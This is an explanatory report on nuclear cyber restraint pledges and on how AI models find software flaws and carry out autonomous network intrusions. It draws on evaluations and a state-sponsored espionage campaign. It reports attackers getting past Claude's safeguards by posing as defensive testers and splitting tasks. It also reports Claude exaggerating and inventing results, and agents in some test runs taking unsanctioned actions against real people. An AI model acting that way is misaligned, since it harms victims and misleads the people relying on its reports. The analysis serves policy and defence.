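# How AI-enabled vulnerability discovery and autonomous intrusion affect nuclear cyber restraint pledges

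## What would a pledge to leave nuclear command networks alone promise?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, links and computers that warns a nuclear-armed state of attack and carries orders to its nuclear forces. Rival states have reasons to break into these networks, chiefly to learn what the other side is planning and sometimes to be able to interfere. A restraint pledge is a state's promise not to conduct specified cyber operations against another state's NC3. Experts from the United States, Russia and China have discussed such pledges since the late 2010s. AI systems that can find software flaws and carry out break-ins raise new doubts about what a pledge would be worth, but those doubts depend on exactly what a government would promise.

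### From warning to order

When a satellite detects heat from what looks like a missile launch, it sends a signal to a ground station and on to a command centre, where officers compare it with radar data and judge whether an attack is under way. They brief the head of state, or whoever else holds authority over nuclear weapons, over a secure line. If that person orders a launch, the order goes to missile crews, submarines and bombers, and the crews check that it is genuine before they act. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so the whole sequence has to fit within that time. Procedures differ between countries, and much of the detail is secret.

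A pledge to leave NC3 alone would cover equipment well beyond the command centre. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace working paper, defines NC3 as all the information and telecommunications systems that support nuclear forces and nuclear decisions. This includes auxiliary systems such as power supplies, because the rest cannot run without them. NC3 also serves as a restraint, letting leaders keep exclusive control of the weapons, call off an alert and stop anyone from using a weapon without an order.

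Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's ability to strike back after an attack. A country can have every missile intact and still lose that ability if the order never reaches the crews. Doubt about NC3 is therefore dangerous in itself. Levite and colleagues warn that a government that detects an intruder in these systems, or wrongly believes it has, could use its weapons quickly for fear of losing the ability to use them later. It might also take less drastic steps that still make accidental war more likely, such as letting local commanders launch on their own authority or planning to fire on warning of an attack, before any warhead has landed. US and Russian experts raised a similar concern in a dialogue that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published as *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), fearing that leaders who lost confidence in their launch channels would act "quickly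 and decisively but perhaps not wisely".

A leader who doubts that the weapons will respond might instead avoid a confrontation, and some strategists see cyber operations against NC3 as useful for that reason. Schneider (2026) leaves open whether uncertainty about cyber weaknesses in NC3 encourages a first strike or has a stabilising effect. No public case settles the question. The accounts of panic and escalation are scenarios that experts reasoned out from open sources, and Levite and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the details of either China's or the United States' ability to attack the other's NC3 or defend its own.

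### One intrusion from entry to effect

In a hypothetical example of a break-in, a company services the radars at an early-warning station, and its engineers use a program that opens technical drawings. When an engineer opens one unusual kind of drawing, a flaw in the program makes the computer run any instructions hidden in the file. This flaw is a vulnerability, a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if the people who could repair it do not know about it.

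An intruder who discovers the flaw builds an exploit, a working method of triggering it, into a drawing. When an engineer opens the file, the intruder's code runs, installs itself so that it survives a restart, and begins to contact the intruder for instructions. The intruder now has a foothold, which is hidden, lasting access to a network. The intruder collects passwords from the engineer's machine, waits until the engineer connects to the station's maintenance network, and sets up another foothold there.

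So far, the intruder has changed nothing that the radar station's staff would notice. What the intruder does next depends on their purpose. Security specialists distinguish harm to confidentiality (copying the radar's maintenance records), integrity (altering its data so that officers see a false picture) and availability (switching it off). The preparation for all three is largely the same, and Levite and colleagues quote a veteran cyber operator as saying "when you are in, you are in".

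People have traditionally done this work with the help of software. An AI agent is an AI system that plans a series of actions toward a goal and carries them out using software tools. Given a target, an agent might look for the flaw, write the exploit, steal the passwords and decide where to go next. An intrusion is autonomous when the agent chooses and performs most of the steps without a person approving each one. A person may still have picked the target and started the agent, which matters when a government promises human control.

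### Three possible promises

The mildest version is a no-disruption pledge, under which a government would not shut down, damage or falsify anything in a rival's NC3 but could still break in and look around. Under a no-entry pledge, it would stay out of those networks altogether, even for spying. A human-decision pledge would bar AI systems from attacking a rival's NC3 unless a human had decided on the attack, so the government could still order one itself.

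An intruder might secretly enter a rival's warning network and read messages for a year, changing nothing and leaving no destructive code behind. This would clearly break a no-entry pledge. It would not break a no-disruption pledge unless it accidentally crashed something, which is a real risk because operators are rarely certain of all the technical effects of their tools. It also would not break a human-decision pledge if an official ordered it. Even if an AI agent broke in without anyone's approval, its government could argue that reading is not an attack. To close that gap, the drafters would have to replace "attack" in the simplest wording of the pledge with "operation" or "intrusion".

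A country that finds unknown code in its warning system cannot see these distinctions and has to guess what the code is for. Levite and colleagues expect that its government may read the foothold as the prelude to an armed conflict and an attack on its nuclear forces. The experts in NTI's dialogue worried that it would mistake a data-collection tool for a time bomb. A no-disruption pledge therefore permits the intrusions whose discovery in peacetime would be most worrying, which is the main argument for the stricter rule.

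The main argument against the stricter rule is that states would lose the intelligence they get from spying on a rival's NC3. Such access can give early warning of a nuclear attack, or reassurance that nobody is preparing one, and it can help to show whether a nuclear alert is defensive. NTI's dialogue played down this loss, arguing that the information would probably not be decisive. Levite and colleagues consider it highly valuable. Their view fits better with the reluctance American experts showed when the Carnegie project put the idea to them.

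### What the two expert groups proposed

That project, a joint study begun in 2017 by Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, examined several versions of a no-entry pledge for what it called "core" NC3. In the most ambitious version, the two governments would agree on a general description of what is off limits, such as command posts, early-warning satellites and radars, delivery systems and the links between them. Alternatively, each government could name some of its own systems. A government that kept its list secret would have to accept that the other might stray into those systems without breaking the pledge. The least demanding version needs no list. A government that found an intruder in a core system would notify the suspected state, which would then have to withdraw or give a reassuring explanation. Any of these commitments could apply only in peacetime.

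The lists matter because of entanglement, the use of the same satellites, links or computers for both nuclear and non-nuclear missions. A government cannot reliably avoid a nuclear network that it mistakes for an ordinary military one.

Chinese participants generally welcomed a no-entry pledge. They thought it would ease the pressure on China to enlarge its arsenal and keep its forces on higher alert. American participants mostly found it inadvisable or impractical. They assumed that China would be the one to start a conflict, and they did not want to give up cyber options for limiting Chinese escalation. They also doubted that China would keep such a promise, and saw no good way for either side to prove that it was complying. Capability may partly explain the disagreement. In 2021, the Chinese participants doubted that China could mount an effective attack on American NC3, and a state gives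 up less by promising not to launch an attack it does not expect to be able to carry out.

So the Carnegie paper is better read as a list of options than as a joint call for a no-entry pledge. Levite and colleagues more firmly recommend internal controls, under which each country would subject its own cyber operations to political, technical, operational, intelligence and legal review. A country could do this unilaterally and in secret. They also suggest a declaration that only the authority who can order nuclear use may order a deliberate attack on NC3, including a cyberattack. Senior leaders would also accept accountability for what their cyber operators do against NC3, even without express permission. The paper's other ideas include sparing space-based warning systems and restraining third parties such as proxies and allies. On third parties, the two sides' positions were reversed, with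 the Americans in favour and the Chinese doubtful that restraint was feasible.

NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, brought together American and Russian experts from outside government, who first met in Moscow in 2019 and continued online through 2021. Their report addresses intrusion more directly. It recommends that both states refrain from attacking or intruding into each other's NC3 and warning systems, even to gather intelligence, in peacetime and in periods of heightened tension. Either state could begin alone with what the report calls a "non-targeting pledge". Any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent would need approval at the same level as the use of a nuclear weapon. The report also urges both states to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, with a possible exception for an attack that severely damages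 NC3.

Participants in the dialogue did not necessarily endorse every recommendation. NTI concedes that high-confidence verification may be very difficult or impossible, so it proposes relying on political commitments and funding research on monitoring.

Both groups, then, wanted the most senior leaders to make decisions about attacks on NC3. That idea is closely related to the human-decision pledge. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed similar versions of that pledge in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

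### What is in force

As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the United States, Russia and China have agreed to any of the three promises, though they may have private understandings. Their presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set out no steps for managing those risks. The account of the meeting in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) includes no commitment on cyber operations. Broader arms control has also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts. Daryl Kimball, writing in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear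 Disarmament?* (2026), noted that Washington still had no arms control negotiations with either Moscow or Beijing, and that the five-power nuclear dialogue in which all three have taken part since 2010 has produced no tangible results on arms control.

States have made promises about cyber operations before. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their countries would not conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property. In 2021 Levite and colleagues reported allegations, especially from the United States, that the agreement no longer held. The United States and Russia have also accepted, through a United Nations expert process, that states should not attack critical civilian infrastructure, but neither this commitment nor the 2015 agreement concerns NC3 as such.

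At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). This is the commitment readers may most easily mistake for a restraint pledge. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

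The Lima statement covers how a state decides to fire its own weapons and places no limit on what it may do to another state's networks. If an American AI agent, without a human decision, broke into a Chinese command network and cut the link to a missile base, the intrusion would violate all three of the promises above. But people in both countries would still control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so neither country would have departed from the statement. Human control would remain formally intact even if an intruder fed false data into a warning system and a person had to decide how to respond to an attack that was not happening. Cyberattacks appear elsewhere in the same readout, but only in a complaint by Biden about Chinese operations against civilian infrastructure.

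All five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty recognises have endorsed some version of human control over nuclear weapons use. As of July 2026, though, they had no agreed definitions and were holding no active talks on putting the principle into practice, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A pledge that humans will make the decisions in cyber operations would need the same definitions, and would have to apply them to agents that may take thousands of small steps after a person starts them.

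AI therefore bears on a future pledge in three ways. First, governments may be less willing to give up access to a rival's NC3 if AI makes zero-days easier to find and footholds easier to keep. Second, an AI agent could commit an unauthorised breach, an act against protected networks that breaks a pledge and that the responsible government did not order, even if that government meant to keep its word. Third, AI could affect monitoring. A state is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into its cyber units, so its rivals would have to rely largely on own-network monitoring, which means checking compliance by looking for intrusions in their own systems. Whether a government could trust the pledge would then depend on how reliably AI-assisted defenders can find those intrusions and work out who was behind them.

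## How well can AI find software flaws and break into networks?

The best AI models of autumn 2026 can find unknown flaws in widely used software, write exploits for many of them, and take over a simulated company network without human help. The public evidence comes from commercial and open-source software, test networks, and attacks on companies and government agencies. None of it comes from NC3. It also covers breaking in much more than staying hidden, which matters because a foothold in a rival's warning system is useful only until someone notices it.

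### How a model looks for a flaw

In the earlier example, a program at a radar station ran instructions hidden in a drawing. To find a flaw like that, an AI model might begin by reading the program's source code, the text its programmers wrote. In the part that opens drawings, it finds that the program reserves a fixed amount of memory for a drawing's title, then copies the title in without checking its length. A very long title might therefore spill into the neighbouring memory. To test this hypothesis, the model makes a drawing with such a title and opens it in the program. If the program crashes, the model traces the crash to its cause and confirms the fault. If the program keeps running, perhaps because another part of it trims long titles first, the model revises the hypothesis or tries a different one.

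The model then has to assess whether an intruder could exploit the fault. An intruder who can control what spills over might be able to run their own instructions on the computer, while one who can't might only be able to crash the program. Modern software has several layers of protection, so an intruder often needs to combine several flaws to get real control.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, used essentially this procedure at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected faults, and then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a fault, with steps to reproduce it.

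Fuzzing, an older automated method, feeds a program millions of random inputs and waits for a crash. Random inputs rarely trigger a flaw that needs an unusual combination of conditions, but a model that reads the code can sometimes work out that combination. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, Mythos Preview found a flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed since 2010. The researchers thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

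The procedure works best where a machine can check the answer. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory faults like the one in the drawing program partly because a standard tool detects them almost without error. They sent Firefox's developers 112 reports of such faults found by an earlier model, and all 112 were genuine. Their results are weaker evidence of how well AI finds flaws that no tool can confirm automatically, such as a badly designed rule about who may log in.

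### Thousands of searches at once

Most single attempts find nothing important, so Carlini and colleagues ran many copies of the model in parallel. The model first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Each copy then searched a different file, starting with the most promising, and a final copy read the bug reports and filtered out the trivial ones. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

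Running a model many times can make it likely to find a serious flaw even if each run has little chance of success. If each run has a probability *p* of finding one, the chance that at least one of *n* independent runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is 63% for 1,000 runs and 99% for 5,000. Real runs are not fully independent, because copies of the same model probably overlook the same flaws, so the gains will tail off sooner than the formula implies.

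A shortage of skilled people used to be the main limit on finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Checking and repairing the flaws now takes longer than finding them. When Carlini and colleagues published, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. The repair delay would not slow a government that wanted to keep such flaws for its own use.

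### Claude Mythos Preview and its critics

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release. Its Project Glasswing programme gave selected companies and open-source developers access so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available. The website Anti-Abuse lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the participants. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering.

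The clearest comparison with earlier models is a test on Firefox. Carlini and colleagues gave models a set of known flaws in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, and asked for working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, which neither of the two earlier Claude models had managed. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to exploit complex flaws and link the pieces into a complete attack had worried them more than its ability to find the flaws.

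The estimate of how many flaws are severe is partly an extrapolation from the 198 reports that human contractors had reviewed. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%.

Some critics dismissed Mythos as marketing hype, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Others accepted the results but doubted that Mythos was a break with the past. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in *The AI Security Landscape* that the newest models were following long-term trends. A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI noted that OpenAI already had a specialised cyber model and that the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group had reported significant progress with its own discovery system. UC Today reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI),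 a government body that tests advanced models, found Mythos roughly level with several rivals on easier single tasks.

Mythos did not stay exceptional for long. By the end of April, AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone could use that model. The claim about long-term trends has held up less well. AISI rates cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need, and tracks the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, but leaves open whether they were outliers or the start of a faster trend. The longest task in the set takes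 an expert 12 hours, and the two models completed nearly all the long ones, so the set can no longer measure their limits.

### From one flaw to a whole network

An intruder can use a model to search for software flaws on their own computers, where it can fail many times without the target knowing. But breaking into a network means working on someone else's machines, where any failed attempt may leave a trace. The intruder also has to find out which machines exist, what they do and which passwords work on them, usually without a copy of the network to practise on.

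The steps also depend on each other. If an attack has 32 steps and no retries, it succeeds about 19% of the time when each step works 95% of the time, and about 72% when each works 99% of the time. An agent can often retry a step or find another way round, so its success depends heavily on how well it recovers from mistakes. But if defenders are alert, each retry raises the risk of discovery.

AISI measures this longer process on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, averaging 22 steps over ten attempts. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that control physical machinery. Because it got stuck in the ordinary office part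 of that network, the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version finished both ranges the following month.

These were easy targets in important ways. The designers had built a route through the network, and the model started with network access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

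### The state of the art in December 2026

AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It represents the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with standard protections and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run.

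| Simulated network | Planted route | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Yes | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
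| Zero Energy, December 2026 | No | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | No | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, and its median cost was about $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range and had expected it to stay difficult for some time. Both successful models formed and tested their own theories about the network and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this before on its ranges. The NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress changes the risks for every organisation.

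Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no passwords. As Thesis9 explains, they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold would, so the test is better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to get into one. AISI kept the range off the internet. That precaution looks wise because agents in 10 of 122 runs of another AISI challenge took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, as Constellation Research reports.

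AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public versions, so the results may overstate what ordinary users could do. This is less of a concern when predicting what a state could do, if it can train its own model or obtain one without such limits. AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do. It has not yet published Zero Energy results for other companies' models.

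Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular, a security-testing company that worked with OpenAI, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system and in an up-to-date mobile device, whose software it had to reverse-engineer. It solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular had rated hard and none of those rated "Elite", the top category. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

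This result seems to conflict with OpenAI's own assessment. GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity (Gooding, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). One criterion for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal, and AISI considers Zero Energy evidence of this ability. The two testers probably mean different things by "hardened". A company network with good standard protections has many parts, and an intruder may need only one weak connection between them, whereas some individual products have had years of expert attention.

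Irregular's scores for evasion, the ability to get past detection, bear more directly on spying. A long-term foothold needs this skill most, but it barely improved between the two models tested. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for its predecessor. The average rose from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks. The comparison covers only two models and a small set of tasks, so the weak result on evasion may not indicate a lasting barrier.

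### What real attackers have done

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code tool to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic identified the group as Chinese and state-sponsored. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

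The human operators chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, and divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. A campaign run this way would not break a human-decision pledge, even though software carried out most of the operation.

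Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but also found that it often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. Claude reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that some security specialists doubted the 80 to 90% figure. Even if the figure is right, it measures the amount of work, not its difficulty. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and a person's choice of target may have mattered more than thousands of automated scans. The number of break-ins is a better guide to what the AI achieved. In 2025 the group broke into a handful of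 about 30 targets, mostly with hacking tools that were already freely available. There are also signs that it passed its lasting access to other teams after the first stage, so the campaign is poor evidence that an AI agent can maintain a foothold by itself.

Anthropic could see the campaign because the attackers were using its service. They would have been harder to spot with an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own computers. In AISI's tests, open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on The Last Ones, and they cost less to run. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the price of one full-length attempt, successful or not, at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI cautioned in its summer results that the narrowing gap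 did not show whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps.

AI use spread among attackers later than many expected after the Mythos announcement. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, but attacks had not risen comparably by late September. Two months later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Criminals and state-sponsored groups were both using an agent framework called Artex, which was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission.

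The NCSC found that these attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key, but faster and more thoroughly than before. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the agents were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that this could change if developers began to design for stealth. The agency's findings are based on attacks that somebody noticed, so they are least likely to include a patient intelligence service using an unknown flaw against a carefully chosen network.

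## Would those abilities work against nuclear command networks?

Vulnerability discovery would carry over much better than autonomous intrusion. An intruder who has a copy of the target's software can use a model to search it for flaws on their own computers, even if the target is isolated. Steering an agent through a network with no outside connection is much harder. No test on NC3 itself is public, so this assessment has to rely on evidence from other systems and a few publicly known accidents.

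Inkstick Media's podcast episode *Can You Hack a Nuke* reasons that nuclear weapons and NC3 are all vulnerable because they all use computers. That is true, but it doesn't explain how an intruder would get in or whether a backup would make the break-in pointless. The answer also differs between countries. Lin (2025) argues that nobody can assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and control without considering a country's forces, infrastructure and doctrine. He is discussing how states use AI in their own systems, but the point applies equally to attacks from outside. Most of the public detail concerns the United States, and Russian or Chinese networks may have quite different weak points.

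### What stands in an intruder's way

Many military networks have no connection to the public internet, a separation called an air gap. Intruders have crossed air gaps before. William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, disclosed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that an infected flash drive in a US military laptop in the Middle East had let hostile code spread to classified and unclassified networks in 2008. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, also travelled on removable drives and damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant.

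An air gap probably hinders an AI agent more than it hinders ordinary malicious code. The leading models run on racks of specialised chips, so an agent that uses one needs a connection to the target to send commands and read the replies. In the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, Claude ran on Anthropic's service while it attacked the victims' networks. Code that crosses an air gap on a flash drive loses this connection. It has to follow prewritten instructions, as Stuxnet did, or carry a model small enough to run on whatever machine it reaches. Such a model would be much weaker than the ones that solved AISI's Zero Energy range, and the oldest military computers could not run it.

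In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that a system for coordinating American nuclear forces ran on an IBM Series/1 computer from the 1970s and used eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks in 2019. That year, the officer in charge of the system told the trade site C4ISRNET that nobody can hack a device that has no internet address.

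Old systems are protected partly because few people still understand them, and AI may erode that protection. A model can work through unfamiliar machine code for days, and GPT-6 Astra has already reverse-engineered a mobile device's software. Old military code would be harder, since models learn from public examples and few of those exist. But old programs often lack the protections that make flaws in modern software hard to exploit.

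The intruder would first need the code. In most of the discovery work described above, the model had the source code and a running copy of the program. A government does not publish its warning software, so a rival would have to steal it or buy the same components, and would still not know how the operators had configured them. An agent without a replica has to learn on the live target. Stuxnet suggests how much testing on a replica can matter. *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the worm at its Dimona nuclear complex on centrifuges of the type Iran used.

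Even after compromising a system, an intruder has to contend with people and equipment outside it. In June 1980, a failed computer chip filled American warning displays with false counts of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert. The check worked because the fault had not affected the sensors. An intruder trying to sustain a false warning would have to plan for the same kind of check.

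### What weakens those protections

The United States is replacing much of this old equipment. Under the Sentinel missile programme, the Air Force plans to lay fibre-optic cable in place of the ageing copper lines that connect its launch centres to the silos. Newer systems can be safer, with better encryption and logs of what each machine does. But they also contain far more software, and more of it comes from commercial suppliers or resembles programs on which models have already practised.

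Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in a study for NTI, list new and expanded vulnerabilities of nuclear forces among the main risks of commercial innovation. They also expect it to bring some benefits, including more reliable warning, so modernisation can reduce some risks while increasing others.

The best public evidence about new military systems comes from GAO's 2018 review of weapons under development. Between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers working without AI routinely found serious cyber vulnerabilities in these weapons, often with simple tools. In one case, a two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. GAO did not name the weapons, so the review does not show how any particular nuclear system would have performed. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a system is secure just because it is military.

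Intruders can get around an air gap through suppliers and maintenance workers, who have to bring updates and spare parts across it. In 2020 intruders hid code in updates to SolarWinds, a network management program, and reached the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads. The Energy Department said that the code had affected only business networks. The case suggests that a commercial supplier can give an intruder a way into a nuclear agency, and that separating office networks from mission networks can limit the damage.

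The number of systems also matters. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, which depend on many networks, platforms and sensors that are not officially part of NC3. An intruder might choose the weakest of these, while the defender has to know about all of them. Automated search therefore favours the intruder, at least until the defender uses the same tools.

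### One satellite system, two kinds of message

Some of those shared systems, such as the American Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, carry both nuclear and conventional traffic. The six satellites can carry a president's orders to nuclear forces despite heavy jamming and the effects of nuclear explosions. Conventional forces also use them, through terminals on ships and trucks, as do allies such as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands.

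In a war over Taiwan, China might want to disrupt AEHF to stop American ships from coordinating. Its commanders could regard this as an ordinary military operation, but officials in Washington would see a threat to one of the systems that carry nuclear orders and would have to consider whether a nuclear attack was coming. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that attacks on such dual-use systems could cause a nuclear escalation that neither side wanted.

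Entanglement also gives an intruder more places to begin, because each conventional terminal has its own operators, software and repair schedule, and many are in places much less secure than a nuclear command post. Breaking into one would not by itself expose nuclear messages, which have their own encryption and procedures. But it might reveal how the satellites allocate their capacity, or help the intruder reach the ground stations that control them.

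The obvious remedy is to separate nuclear from conventional missions. The US Space Force is buying different satellites for strategic and tactical messages, which would make it easier for a pledge to name the systems that are off limits. Until the older satellites that carry both are retired, a government that pledged to avoid nuclear networks would also have to give up some conventional targets.

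### What an intruder could do with access

Access could let an intruder read traffic, delay messages, corrupt warning data or block an order. These need very different amounts of control.

To read traffic, an intruder must either break the encryption or gain access to a place where messages are unencrypted, such as the computer on which someone writes them. The intruder also needs a way to get copies out. This may be the harder part on an isolated network, since data has to leave by the same drives and visiting laptops that brought the code in. AI would help with the analysis because a model can sort a large volume of stolen messages much faster than a team of linguists.

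An intruder can delay a message without understanding it, and may need to control only some of the equipment that carries it. A five-minute delay would hardly matter on an ordinary day but would use up a sixth of a half-hour missile flight. Senders normally have other channels, so the intruder must slow those too or hope that staff are slow to switch. Delays are also hard to attribute because they look like ordinary faults.

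Corrupting warning data takes much more knowledge. A false attack has to look right to experienced officers, stay consistent as the imaginary missiles move, and appear in both the satellite and radar data, since officers compare the two. Stuxnet did something similar on a small scale when it replayed normal readings to the Natanz operators while damaging the centrifuges, but its developers knew that equipment in detail. An intruder who only wanted to create doubt would have an easier job, since a contradiction between two sensors could be enough.

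Blocking an order is the most demanding task, because the order can travel by several routes, including land lines, satellites, low-frequency radio and aircraft. If an intruder has a 90% chance of blocking each of five independent routes, the chance of blocking all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The intruder would also have to do this at a moment someone else chose, without ever having tried it. But if the routes share an encryption device or a piece of software, one flaw could defeat several of them together, and the intruder's chances would be much better than the formula implies. AI that quickly searches commercial software for flaws is most dangerous to NC3 when routes share components in this way.

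The abilities AI has shown bring a state closer to spying on NC3 or disrupting parts of it than to reliably disarming a rival. A cautious attacker would not launch a first strike that depended on blocking every order to retaliate, though the defender may be less sure that the attacker would hold back.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with fifty Minuteman III missiles, about a ninth of the American land-based force, for most of an hour. Five underground launch centres shared responsibility for the missiles, and each could monitor all fifty. The centres query the missiles in a fixed sequence. Marc Ambinder reported in *The Atlantic* that a computer in one centre began sending signals out of turn, which caused more and more missiles to return error codes. The crews took all five centres offline to stop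 the disruption, then restarted them one at a time.

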